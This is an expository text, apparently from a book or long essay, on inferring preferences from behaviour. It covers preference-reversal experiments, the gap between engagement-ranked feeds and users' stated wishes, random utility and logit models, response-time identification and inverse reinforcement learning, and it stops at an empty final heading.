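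Functionalists and followers of Dennett can disagree about facts too. Carol may bet on rain because she thinks it is likely, or because she needs money for a taxi when it rains. An interpreter can ask her, or watch whether she takes an umbrella. But suppose that nothing she could ever say or do would favour one explanation over the other. A follower of Dennett would conclude that there is no further fact about which is correct. A functionalist could hold that there is one, if the state that produces her bets is connected to her other states as a belief about rain is, and not as a need for money is.

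## When choices and stated evaluations disagree

An interpreter who uses everything Tony says and does as evidence needs most of it to point the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets for which it often doesn't. One pair was:

- Safer bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar.
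- Riskier bet: a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars.

The safer bet is worth $3.95 on average and the riskier one $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

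Someone who ranks one bet above another should ask a higher price to sell it. In one experiment, students chose the safer of two bets about half the time, but 127 of them later put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but putting a higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

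These students knew that no money was at stake, so they may not have thought hard. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic had 14 students play for money. After a student named his price for a bet, a roulette wheel set an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the amount offered, and otherwise he played it. A student who asks too much may lose an offer he would have liked, and one who asks too little may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to him. Six students still reversed whenever they could, and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* also reports reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

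The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods were producing the effect. They described the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations, including poor incentives, confusion and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists. They then paid one group a flat fee and let another play for real money. People who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one about 56 per cent of the time in the flat-fee group and about 70 per cent of the time in the real-money group. Playing for real money did not remove the effect and seemed to make it stronger.

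### Is it only error?

Perhaps each student had a stable preference and sometimes reported it wrongly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea on their own data. In the first experiment, the choices and prices combined as follows:

| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

If people make random mistakes less than half the time, those mistakes pull the reported shares towards 50 per cent. Only 11.6 per cent of the pairs of prices favoured the safer bet, so at most 11.6 per cent of true preferences could have favoured it. Fewer than half of the choices should then have favoured it too, but 51 per cent did.

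The students do not seem to have chosen at random, although the margin looks thin because coin tosses would have come close to 51 per cent. Students were more than twice as likely to price the safer bet higher after choosing it than after choosing the other bet, whereas coin tosses would have had no connection with the prices. Most students also never described a preference as "slight". Lichtenstein and Slovic's equations lead to the same conclusion. If p is the share who truly prefer the safer bet, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

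In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose the safer of two bets all three times he saw the pair. Yet he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the riskier bet varied, as noisy measurements would, but he always priced it above the bet he chose.

Randomness may still partly explain reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute them to a combination of randomness and the way people are asked to respond. They also note that James Cox and Grether made reversals less frequent in 1996.

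A stable preference could also survive if one method were biased, as a thermometer can read three degrees too high every time. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman looked for the bias by adding a sum of money to each pair of bets. Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet but prices it at 3.60 dollars and the riskier one at 6. They would pick an amount between her prices, such as 3.80, and have her choose between that amount and each bet. Her answers indicate where the reversal came from:

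| She takes 3.80 dollars over | She takes over 3.80 dollars | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| both bets | neither bet | She overpriced the riskier bet | about 66% |
| the riskier bet | the safer bet | She overpriced the riskier bet and underpriced the safer one | about 18% |
| neither bet | both bets | She underpriced the safer bet | about 6% |
| the safer bet | the riskier bet | Her choices form a cycle | about 10% |

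In nine out of ten reversals, the choices were consistent with one another but not with the prices, usually because people overpriced the riskier bet. Tversky and his colleagues suggested that people who have to answer in dollars give extra weight to the prize because it is also in dollars.

However, "overpriced" here means only that the price was too high to fit her choices. Someone who trusted the prices could equally say that she undervalued the riskier bet when choosing. Her price is also a choice, because under the roulette procedure, asking 6 dollars for a bet commits her to keeping it if the offer is 5.

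### Preferences made by the question

Slovic and other psychologists have defended a more radical view, that people often have no preference between such bets until somebody asks. They construct one while answering, and different questions lead them to construct different ones. A better method would help us find out which bet the woman preferred before the experiment if she had a stable preference that was measured with error, but not if she had no preference until she constructed one during the experiment.

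Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of pricing fits this view. They think a person who prices an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars needs hardly any adjustment, while a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars needs a lot. When she chooses between two bets, she has no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

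An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports their account. People chose the safer bet more often when the riskier bet's possible loss was larger compared with the safer bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but this made no difference to the prices they gave. The ratio between the amounts the two bets could win was correlated with the prices (0.55) but not with the choices (−0.03). These results are hard to explain if both tasks measure a single ranking with random error, since a feature that matters to the ranking should affect both choices and prices.

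It is less decisive against the possibility that a measurement is biased. The same two psychologists had earlier found that ratings of how attractive a bet is depend mainly on probabilities, as choices do. Ratings and choices could share a bias towards probabilities, so their agreement doesn't show that prices are the biased measure.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also matched the bets closely in average value, which makes them unusually hard to compare. Nobody needs to construct a preference for winning 16 dollars over losing 2. So the experiments are good evidence that people construct some preferences, and poor evidence that they construct all of them. (The difficulty also matters to AI developers, who sometimes ask people to rate outputs singly and sometimes to compare them.)

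### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

Behaviour and stated evaluations also disagree outside the laboratory. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of the algorithm that Twitter used to rank posts. The algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with a tweet, for example by replying to it, reposting it or lingering on it, and favoured tweets with high predicted engagement.

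In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

The table gives the average difference between answers for the algorithm's tweets and answers for the most recent ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers for the recent tweets varied.

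| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other political side | −0.17 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with tweets in chronological order. Yet users in the audit only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological timeline. The differences in what they wanted were small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 survey. The audit inferred users' behaviour from the algorithm's selections and Twitter's experiments, rather than recording what each user did with each tweet.

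Milli and colleagues call engagement "revealed preference", but it differs from the purchases that Samuelson had in mind. A shopper who buys rice could have bought beans instead. A user who replies to an infuriating tweet has chosen to reply rather than scroll past, but she has not chosen to see the tweet. She can, without contradiction, reply to it and wish that Twitter had never shown it to her.

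Newer evidence suggests that how well people's choices match their stated values depends heavily on which behaviour is counted. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. Among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended slightly to conflict with users' stated values (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts also matched their values, but their replies matched much less, and Democrats' replies tended to conflict with their values.

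X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so its algorithm may be learning mostly from replies, the behaviour that fits users' stated values worst. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. But if it is right, the conflict is partly between two kinds of behaviour, replying and liking.

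### What each reading makes of the gap

Suppose a user replies to hostile political tweets most evenings but tells researchers that she doesn't want to see them. On the choice reading, she has one disposition to reply when she sees such a tweet and another to say she doesn't want them when she is surveyed. Neither is a mistaken report of the other. An advertiser who wants to predict what she does in the evenings should use the first, but the choice reading gives a designer no reason to build her feed around one rather than the other.

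Suppose a woman tells a survey that she prefers a calmer feed but keeps replying to hostile posts. A defender of the evaluative reading can say that she has one ranking, which either her survey answer or her replies misrepresent. Perhaps she ranks calm evenings higher and replies on impulse, or perhaps she enjoys the fights and is embarrassed to admit it. Hausman's account does not automatically favour the survey answer. If she knows she could scroll past and replies anyway, then at that moment she prefers replying to scrolling past, whereas her survey answer compares feeds.

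She may also have had no view about which tweets she wanted until the researchers asked. Letting her control the feed would help distinguish these possibilities. If she removed the hostile tweets and was still content with the setting months later, that would suggest her survey answer reflected a lasting evaluation. If her setting depended on how the menu worded the options, that would suggest she constructed her preference when asked.

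### Looking for the preference beneath the mistakes

Many behavioural economists want to give people what they prefer, but they can't do this by following choices that contradict one another. A common solution is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Critics call this preference purification.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that preference purification implicitly models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They consider this model psychologically and philosophically problematic. In this model, the shell distorts what the inner agent wants, and the economist's task is to remove the distortion.

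If the woman reasoned correctly about the two bets, she would see that they are worth almost the same on average. But that wouldn't settle how much she should care about a near-certain win compared with a large prize. Unless she has already settled that, she may have no preference between the bets even after her mistakes are corrected.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tried something close to purification on people. They interviewed 11 of the students who had played for money and pressed them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed one only after hearing how an experimenter could drain their points by selling them the riskier bet at their own high price, swapping it for the safer one, and buying that back at their low price. Two refused to change anything. Most people can evidently be talked into consistency, but a student can become consistent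 by changing either his choice or his prices. Because the interviewer also grew more insistent, it is doubtful that the interviews uncovered preferences the students had all along.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification without assuming an inner rational agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural version, an economist can ask which preferences would be coherent for the woman without imagining a perfect reasoner inside her. This removes the implausible psychology, but it does not by itself determine whether to lower her price or change her choice, since either would make her coherent.

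Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 to do without a hidden preference. They rank A above B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, in any setting. If C(S, d) is what she would choose from menu S in setting d, the rule is:

A P* B if, for every S that contains both and every d, B is not in C(S, d).

The relation P* cannot contain a cycle if the chooser sometimes faces a menu made up of all the options in that cycle. She would have to choose one of them, and the cycle would rank another option on the menu above it. But P* never ranks an available option above the one she chooses.

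P* can still leave some pairs of options unranked. For example, the woman who prices the safer bet at 3.60 dollars and the riskier one at 6 might take 5 dollars over the riskier bet in a direct choice. She would always take 5 dollars over the safer bet, which can't win her more than 4, and she takes the safer bet over the riskier one whenever both are on offer. But when pricing, she would keep the riskier bet rather than take 5 dollars, so P* does not rank those two. P* is therefore neither complete nor transitive.

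P* has gaps where people most want guidance. If our Twitter user picks the hostile feed at night and the calm one in the morning, P* ranks neither as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to fill some gaps by discarding choices people made while misunderstanding their options, such as Sam's choice of a spoonful of wasabi. That works well for Sam, but the woman with the bets knows the odds and the prizes in both tasks, so an economist who discards her prices needs another reason to think her choices are the better guide.

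## What a preference is when choices vary

Bernheim and Rangel rank A above B only if a person never chooses B when she could have A. Suppose a woman orders coffee on 73 of 100 mornings and tea on the other 27, at the same counter and the same price. Under their rule, neither drink ranks above the other, even though she usually orders coffee.

A fixed ranking can't describe her choices either. If she ranks coffee above tea and always takes what she ranks higher, she should order coffee 100 times. If she is indifferent, she may order either drink on any morning, but the ranking doesn't make 73 coffees more likely than 50 or 10. Taking a cent off the price of tea should also then make her order tea every day, which seems unlikely.

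Economists often deal with varying choices by adding a random part to utility, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) note in *Time Will Tell*. A drink's utility on a given morning is then

U = v + ε,

where v stays the same and ε varies from morning to morning. She orders whichever drink has the higher U that day.

### From handwriting to travel

The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in 1927 to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two specimens repeatedly doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces a reaction whose strength varies around a typical value, and that the observer picks the specimen that produces the stronger reaction on that occasion.

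In his simplest case, the reactions to both specimens vary independently with the same standard deviation σ. If S is a specimen's typical value, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, then

P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B) / (σ√2)).

An observer who picks A 73 per cent of the time therefore has typical values about 0.87σ apart.

In 1959 another psychologist, Duncan Luce, started from the choice probabilities themselves. His axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options become available. It implies that each option has a positive weight, and that its chance of being picked is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. If coffee has a weight of 73 and tea 27, adding juice with a weight of 20 lowers their chances to about 61 and 22.5 per cent, but the odds between them are still 73 to 27.

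The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak connected the two approaches in 1960. McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that they proved every model of Luce's kind can be generated by some random utility model. They also asked which choice probabilities could come from a mixture of rankings. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, tea over juice and juice over coffee, each 73 per cent of the time. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of these three choices, so under any mixture the three percentages add up to at most 200. Hers add up to 219, so no mixture of rankings can produce her choice probabilities.

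Daniel McFadden, also an economist, wanted formulas he could fit to data on decisions such as where people live and how they travel to the shops. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, he developed the version economists now use most.

### Deriving the logit formula

Suppose the random parts for coffee and tea are independent, and each is at most y with probability exp(−e^(−y)). Statisticians call this a Gumbel distribution. It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

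Let d be the gap between the fixed parts, v_C − v_T. The woman orders coffee if ε_T is less than ε_C + d. If ε_C happens to be y, the chance of this is exp(−e^(−(y+d))). To get her overall chance of ordering coffee, we average over all values of y, weighting each by its density, e^(−y) exp(−e^(−y)):

P(coffee) = ∫ exp(−e^(−(y+d))) · e^(−y) exp(−e^(−y)) dy.

Substituting s = e^(−y) gives an integral from zero to infinity:

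P(coffee) = ∫ exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(v_C) turns this into

P(coffee) = e^(v_C) / (e^(v_C) + e^(v_T)).

This is the logit formula for two options. With more options, the same substitution gives a denominator with one term per option, which is Luce's rule with e^v as the weight. McFadden also proved the converse, that if the random parts are independent and share one distribution, only the distribution used here produces Luce's rule.

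With two options, the logit formula is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a score and the chance that one is chosen over the other depends on the difference between their scores. Researchers use the same formula to infer an agent's rewards from its actions and to train AI systems on people's comparisons.

| Score difference | Chance of picking the higher-scoring item |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
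| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The coffee drinker's scores for coffee and tea therefore differ by about 1. If she also picked tea over juice 73 per cent of the time, her scores for coffee and juice would differ by about 2, and the model would predict that she picks coffee over juice 88 per cent of the time.

### Four meanings of the random part

The formula doesn't specify why ε varies. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention noise in how a person perceives the options, temporary changes in her tastes, and unobserved differences between people. The economist may also not know something about her circumstances. Suppose a café's till shows 73 coffees and 27 teas. Any of these could be true:

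| What varies | Why 27 of the orders were for tea | What the customers prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances the observer doesn't know about | She had a meeting on those mornings | Tea before meetings, coffee otherwise |
| The person ordering | The orders came from 100 people, and 27 of them like tea better | Coffee for 73 people, tea for 27 |
| Her tastes | She felt like tea on those mornings | Whichever drink she ordered that day |
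| Her accuracy | She pressed the wrong button | Coffee, every time |

A score difference of 1 fits all four cases equally well. But if the café served only coffee, it would correct 27 mistakes in the last case and give out 27 unwanted drinks in the others.

Other evidence could help separate these explanations. A screen asking "Tea, are you sure?" would remove most of the tea orders if they were slips. Names on the receipts would show whether 100 people had ordered or one. Distinguishing a change in taste from an unknown circumstance is harder, because something usually causes a change in taste. If she wants tea after a bad night's sleep, an economist who doesn't know how she slept will call her tastes unstable, while one who does can describe the options more fully and give her a fixed ranking.

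The cases also conflict with different parts of Hausman's account. If she has meetings, her preference between coffee and tea depends on context. If her tastes change, her preference isn't stable. If she presses the wrong button, she doesn't choose the drink she prefers. The 100 customers can satisfy all of his axioms, because each may have a complete, stable ranking and follow it. Attributing their combined orders to a single person would be a mistake.

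McFadden pointed out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population in which each person has a fixed utility function but these functions differ between people. He found this appealing because the population fits the classical picture of rational consumers. Thurstone was more cautious, but he thought his law for a single observer could be extended to a group in practice, as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features.

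When a group is split, the size of the majority is also little evidence of how strong people's preferences are. Suppose the 73 coffee drinkers would each gain 1 unit from getting coffee instead of tea, while the 27 tea drinkers would each lose 4. Serving everyone coffee would then gain 73 units and lose 108, if it makes sense to add up different people's gains and losses at all. Sales would be the same if the tea drinkers only slightly preferred tea.

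### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom seems plausible except when two options resemble each other. In the usual example, half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. Commuters who don't care about colour should not change how they travel, so 50 per cent should still drive and 25 per cent take each kind of bus.

The logit formula instead predicts that each option will get a third of the commuters. Driving and the red bus were equally popular, so they have equal weights, and the blue bus has the same weight as the red one. The formula therefore implies that adding a bus that differs only in color would lead one driver in three to stop driving. McFadden makes the same point with two bicycles and a pony, and credits the economist Gérard Debreu with raising the objection in 1960.

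The mistake is to assume that the random parts are independent. A commuter who dislikes buses dislikes both colours, so ε for the red bus and ε for the blue bus should rise and fall together. If they are independent, adding the second bus gives bus travel another chance at a high ε.

Whether the assumption is reasonable therefore depends on what the random part represents. If it represents differences in how much people like buses, the assumption fails. If commuters have fixed rankings but sometimes press the wrong button on a ticket machine, the assumption is reasonable, because adding a second bus gives those who prefer to drive another way to make a mistake.

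Similarity between options can make the Bradley-Terry model's predictions implausible even when people compare only two options at a time. Suppose children split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, but 99 per cent would take the bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one. The model gives the plain bicycle and the pony equal scores, so it predicts that 99 per cent would also take the bicycle with a bell over the pony. But adding a bell is unlikely to change the choice of nearly every child who preferred the pony.

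Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which random parts can be correlated. (Hausman here is the economist Jerry Hausman, not the philosopher.) Such models can describe the buses correctly, but they required a lot of computation. In 1976, McFadden considered a general model of this kind impractical for more than four options.

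### Strong preferences and steady choices

In Thurstone's formula, the gap between two typical values appears only after it has been divided by σ. The same is true of the logit formula if we let the amount of noise vary. With noise of size k, it becomes

P(coffee) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/k)).

A gap of 1 with k = 1 and a gap of 10 with k = 10 both give 73 per cent. Economists usually set k to 1, and so measure utility in units of noise. Thurstone had likewise used the spread of reactions as his unit, a unit he later called "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

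This matters when we compare people. Suppose the coffee drinker's brother orders coffee 95 per cent of the time, which makes his score difference about 3. He may care three times as much as the coffee drinker about having coffee rather than tea, or he may care equally and choose with a third of the noise. We can't tell which by observing more of the same choices.

Even for one person, a large score difference does not always mean that much is at stake. The difference measures how reliably the person picks one option over the other, which can be a poor guide to how much she would mind getting the wrong one. Someone offered either 10 or 11 dollars will take the 11 almost every time, so the score difference is large, though the extra dollar may hardly matter to her. The same person might waver for weeks between two careers, and the score difference may then be small even though the careers would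 give her very different lives.

### What response times add

Choices alone don't even establish which drink has the higher average utility. The logit formula settles this by assuming that the random difference in utility between the two drinks is symmetric around d. Without that symmetry, tea could have the higher average utility even though the woman chooses it less often, because she may want it badly on the 27 mornings she chooses it and hardly care which drink she has on the other 73.

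In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person can take 1 dollar for certain or a 1-in-20 chance of 20 dollars. Her utility from m dollars is m^α, where α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 as her attitude to risk changes. She takes the sure dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. But the gamble has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because its advantage when she is most willing to take risks is larger than its disadvantage when she is most cautious.

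But that average depends on the choice of unit. The formula m^α gives 1 dollar a utility of 1 in every mood. We could instead divide her utilities by 20^α, so that 20 dollars has a utility of 1 in every mood. All her choices would stay the same, but the sure dollar would now have the higher average, also by about 0.05. Averaging over one person's moods raises the same difficulty as averaging over different people.

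Response times can help identify preferences because people tend to decide faster when one option is much better for them than the other. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) cite extensive laboratory evidence for this and some evidence from outside the laboratory, such as journal editors taking longer over papers whose quality makes the decision close.

The main theorem in *Time Will Tell* uses this regularity. Suppose we time the woman's orders and count how many coffees and teas she has ordered within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If coffee is level or ahead at every cut-off, and strictly ahead at some, then coffee has the higher average utility. In symbols, let p be the share of coffee orders, and let F_C(t) and F_T(t) be the shares of coffee and tea orders that take her at most t seconds. The condition is:

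p · F_C(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_T(t) for every t.

To see why this works, let D be the utility of coffee minus the utility of tea on a given morning. Her fast orders come from mornings when D is far from zero in either direction. If coffee leads at every cut-off, then for any size x, D is above x at least as often as it is below −x. The average of D is

∫ [P(D > x) − P(D < −x)] dx, for x from zero to infinity,

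so it can't be negative. If she ordered 15 of her 27 teas within the first second but only 5 of her coffees, the condition would fail, and the question would stay open despite her 73 coffees.

The theorem requires no particular shape for the random part, but it has other conditions:

- She must face the same choice often enough for an economist to estimate how her response times are distributed.
- A larger difference in utility must produce a faster decision, by the same rule for both options.
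- The random part must average zero and leave no gaps in the range of possible differences.

The economist doesn't need to know the exact rule linking utility to speed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that data from any model with a symmetric random part and such a rule will satisfy the condition, so someone who trusts the logit formula loses nothing by checking the condition. Benkert and colleagues later proved versions that let the rule vary across pairs of options.

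The second condition also makes the woman's moods comparable, by making the substantial assumption that equally fast decisions reflect equally strong preferences. By this standard, a Twitter user who replies immediately to a hostile post strongly prefers replying to scrolling past. A defender of the evaluative reading might say that she replied before she had compared anything. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses complicate the evidence on speed.

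The assumption is stronger still when researchers average over people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) does this for people who label data for AI systems. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for each option builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. If we ignore response times, the model reduces to the logit formula, as *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster on average, but some people answer quickly whatever their preferences, so researchers have to separate a labeller's usual speed from the strength of her preferences before averaging.

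### Later tests

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, tested a related theorem that does assume a symmetric random part. It lets an economist rank two lotteries by comparing each with a third. If someone usually picks A over C quickly, and B over C slowly, then A is probably further above C than B is, so A should rank above B. (The theorem's measure of speed also takes into account how often she makes each choice.)

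Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested their method on data from two existing experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between the same pairs of lotteries. It correctly predicted 76 and 72 per cent of the choices that it had not used to work out the rankings. Standard methods, which fit a formula for attitudes to risk, correctly predicted at most 60 and 59 per cent. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani attribute the improvement to their weaker assumptions, but their method also used response times, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

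The advantage disappeared when the researchers predicted how often people would pick each lottery. To do this, they had to assume that the random part has the same distribution for every pair, as the logit formula does. In each experiment, at least one standard method had smaller errors. The method also needs data that few shops or websites have. In the larger experiment, each person faced every pair 48 times.

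Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used the same two experiments to test whether people had consistent rankings at all. Someone whose usual choices form a cycle may have a transitive ranking and choose noisily. Noise matters most when two options are close, and people choose slowly between close options, so a cycle caused by noise should include at least one slow choice. In one experiment, about 54 per cent of the cycles contained only choices that were fast by that person's own standards, and in the other about 90 per cent did. The researchers also found cycles that they could not attribute to noise when they applied a stricter test based on the response-time theorem.

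The method that predicted about three-quarters of the choices in these experiments assumes that everyone has a utility function. No utility function fits a genuine cycle, so such cycles may explain some of the method's errors.

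## Inferring rewards from behaviour

A woman who orders coffee gets it directly, but when she walks to lunch, most of her steps matter only because of where they lead. She may turn left at the corner only because the café is at the end of the street. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer what someone wants from sequences of actions like these. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey of the field defines IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour.

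In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns to collect as much reward as possible. A state is a situation the machine can be in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy assigns an action to every state, and a reward function R assigns a number to every state. A reward one step away is multiplied by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the researcher knows the policy or has seen some of the actions, and tries to infer R.

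### Ng and Russell's condition

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Let P₁ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to every state under the policy's action, and let Pₐ contain the same probabilities for another action a. Let V list the expected total discounted reward from each state when the agent follows the policy. Then V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

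The policy is optimal exactly when no other action would lead to better states on average. For every action a, and in every state, this means:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The reward for the present state drops out of the comparison, because the agent gets it whatever it does next.

Suppose Alice can walk from home to a café or to a doughnut shop, and stays at whichever she chooses. With γ = 0.9, staying in a place with reward r is worth r + 0.9r + 0.81r and so on, or 10r. If she goes to the café, the condition requires only that the café's reward be at least as high as the doughnut shop's. The rewards for the café and the doughnut shop could be 1 and 0, 5 and 4.9, or −2 and −3. Her reward for being at home can be anything.

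A reward of zero everywhere also fits Alice's behaviour. V is then zero in every state, so both sides of the condition are zero whatever Alice does. Afriat's theorem had to exclude a similar function, which gives every basket the same number.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's solution was to pick the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they maximised the gap in value between the best action and the next best, limited how large rewards could be, and penalised large rewards to keep the function simple. If Alice's rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is small, the result is 1 for the café, −1 for the doughnut shop and 0 for home. This makes the doughnut shop as bad for her as the café is good, but someone who liked both places and slightly preferred the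 café would have taken the same walk.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed keeping many possible reward functions and giving each a probability. Their Bayesian method combines the researcher's prior beliefs with how well each function explains the person's actions, and uses logit noise to allow for mistakes. Suppose the researcher considers only two possibilities, that going to the café is worth 1 more to Alice than going to the doughnut shop, or 1 less, and initially thinks them equally likely. One walk to the café raises the probability of the first to 73 per cent, and three walks raise it to 95. The result depends on which possibilities the researcher started with. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) extended the approach by also putting probabilities on how the person's policy depends on her rewards.

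Maximum-entropy methods assume that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying what they do. In simple cases, this makes the chance of each path proportional to e raised to its total reward. The researcher then looks for the rewards that make the observed paths most likely. If Alice goes to the café nine times in ten, a reward of zero everywhere now fits badly, because it predicts that she will go to each place equally often.

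A researcher who only wants a machine to copy Alice may not need the right reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

### What IRL adds to revealed preference theory

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory similar in spirit to IRL. The parts correspond closely:

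| | Revealed preference theory | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prices and purchases | States and the actions taken in them |
| What the person can get | Any basket within her budget | Wherever her actions can take her |
| Rationality assumption | She buys the basket she ranks highest | She maximises expected total reward, perhaps with noise |
| Beliefs | She knows the goods and the prices | She knows where each action leads |
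| What the researcher infers | A utility function over baskets | A reward function over states |

The main addition is an explicit model of planning. A shopper's utility function ranks the baskets she chooses between, but Alice's reward function applies to places, so the researcher has to calculate which street a person with those rewards would take. Hausman similarly distinguishes preferences among consequences from preferences among actions.

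Inferring rewards is useful when circumstances change. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial trades. An economist who has only a record of how investors trade today cannot work out how they would trade under the tax, but she could if she knew what they were trying to achieve.

### How much more evidence helps

Noise rules out the zero reward, but other ambiguities remain. Suppose Alice walks from home to the corner in one step and from the corner to the café in another. We add 4.5 to her reward for reaching the corner and subtract 5 from her reward for leaving it in any direction. From home, the later loss of 5 is discounted to 4.5, so the two changes cancel and she has no reason to walk differently. We therefore can't tell from her route whether she enjoys the first half of the walk and dislikes the second.

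A researcher can pick any function Φ of the states and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′. This is called potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are best.

Observing people in different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. In a single environment with n states, one number per state remains undetermined. Rolland and colleagues consider two people who have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities or discount factors. A researcher can recover their rewards, up to an added constant, exactly when a matrix built from the transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2n − 1. For example, a researcher could observe Alice in two towns with different streets, provided that she wants the same things in both and her behaviour fits the maximum-entropy model.

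Rolland and colleagues prove that some rewards stay hidden however many people we observe if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. Alice may carry an umbrella because she dislikes getting wet, but how much she enjoys sunshine for its own sake doesn't affect what she should do, because she can't change the weather.

Recent work has mostly described the ambiguity without removing it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes exactly which reward functions remain indistinguishable under each common model of behaviour. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati et al., 2024) presents algorithms that return all the reward functions compatible with the data instead of picking one. Researchers writing in 2026 still call the problem ill-posed.

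### Three explanations of one walk

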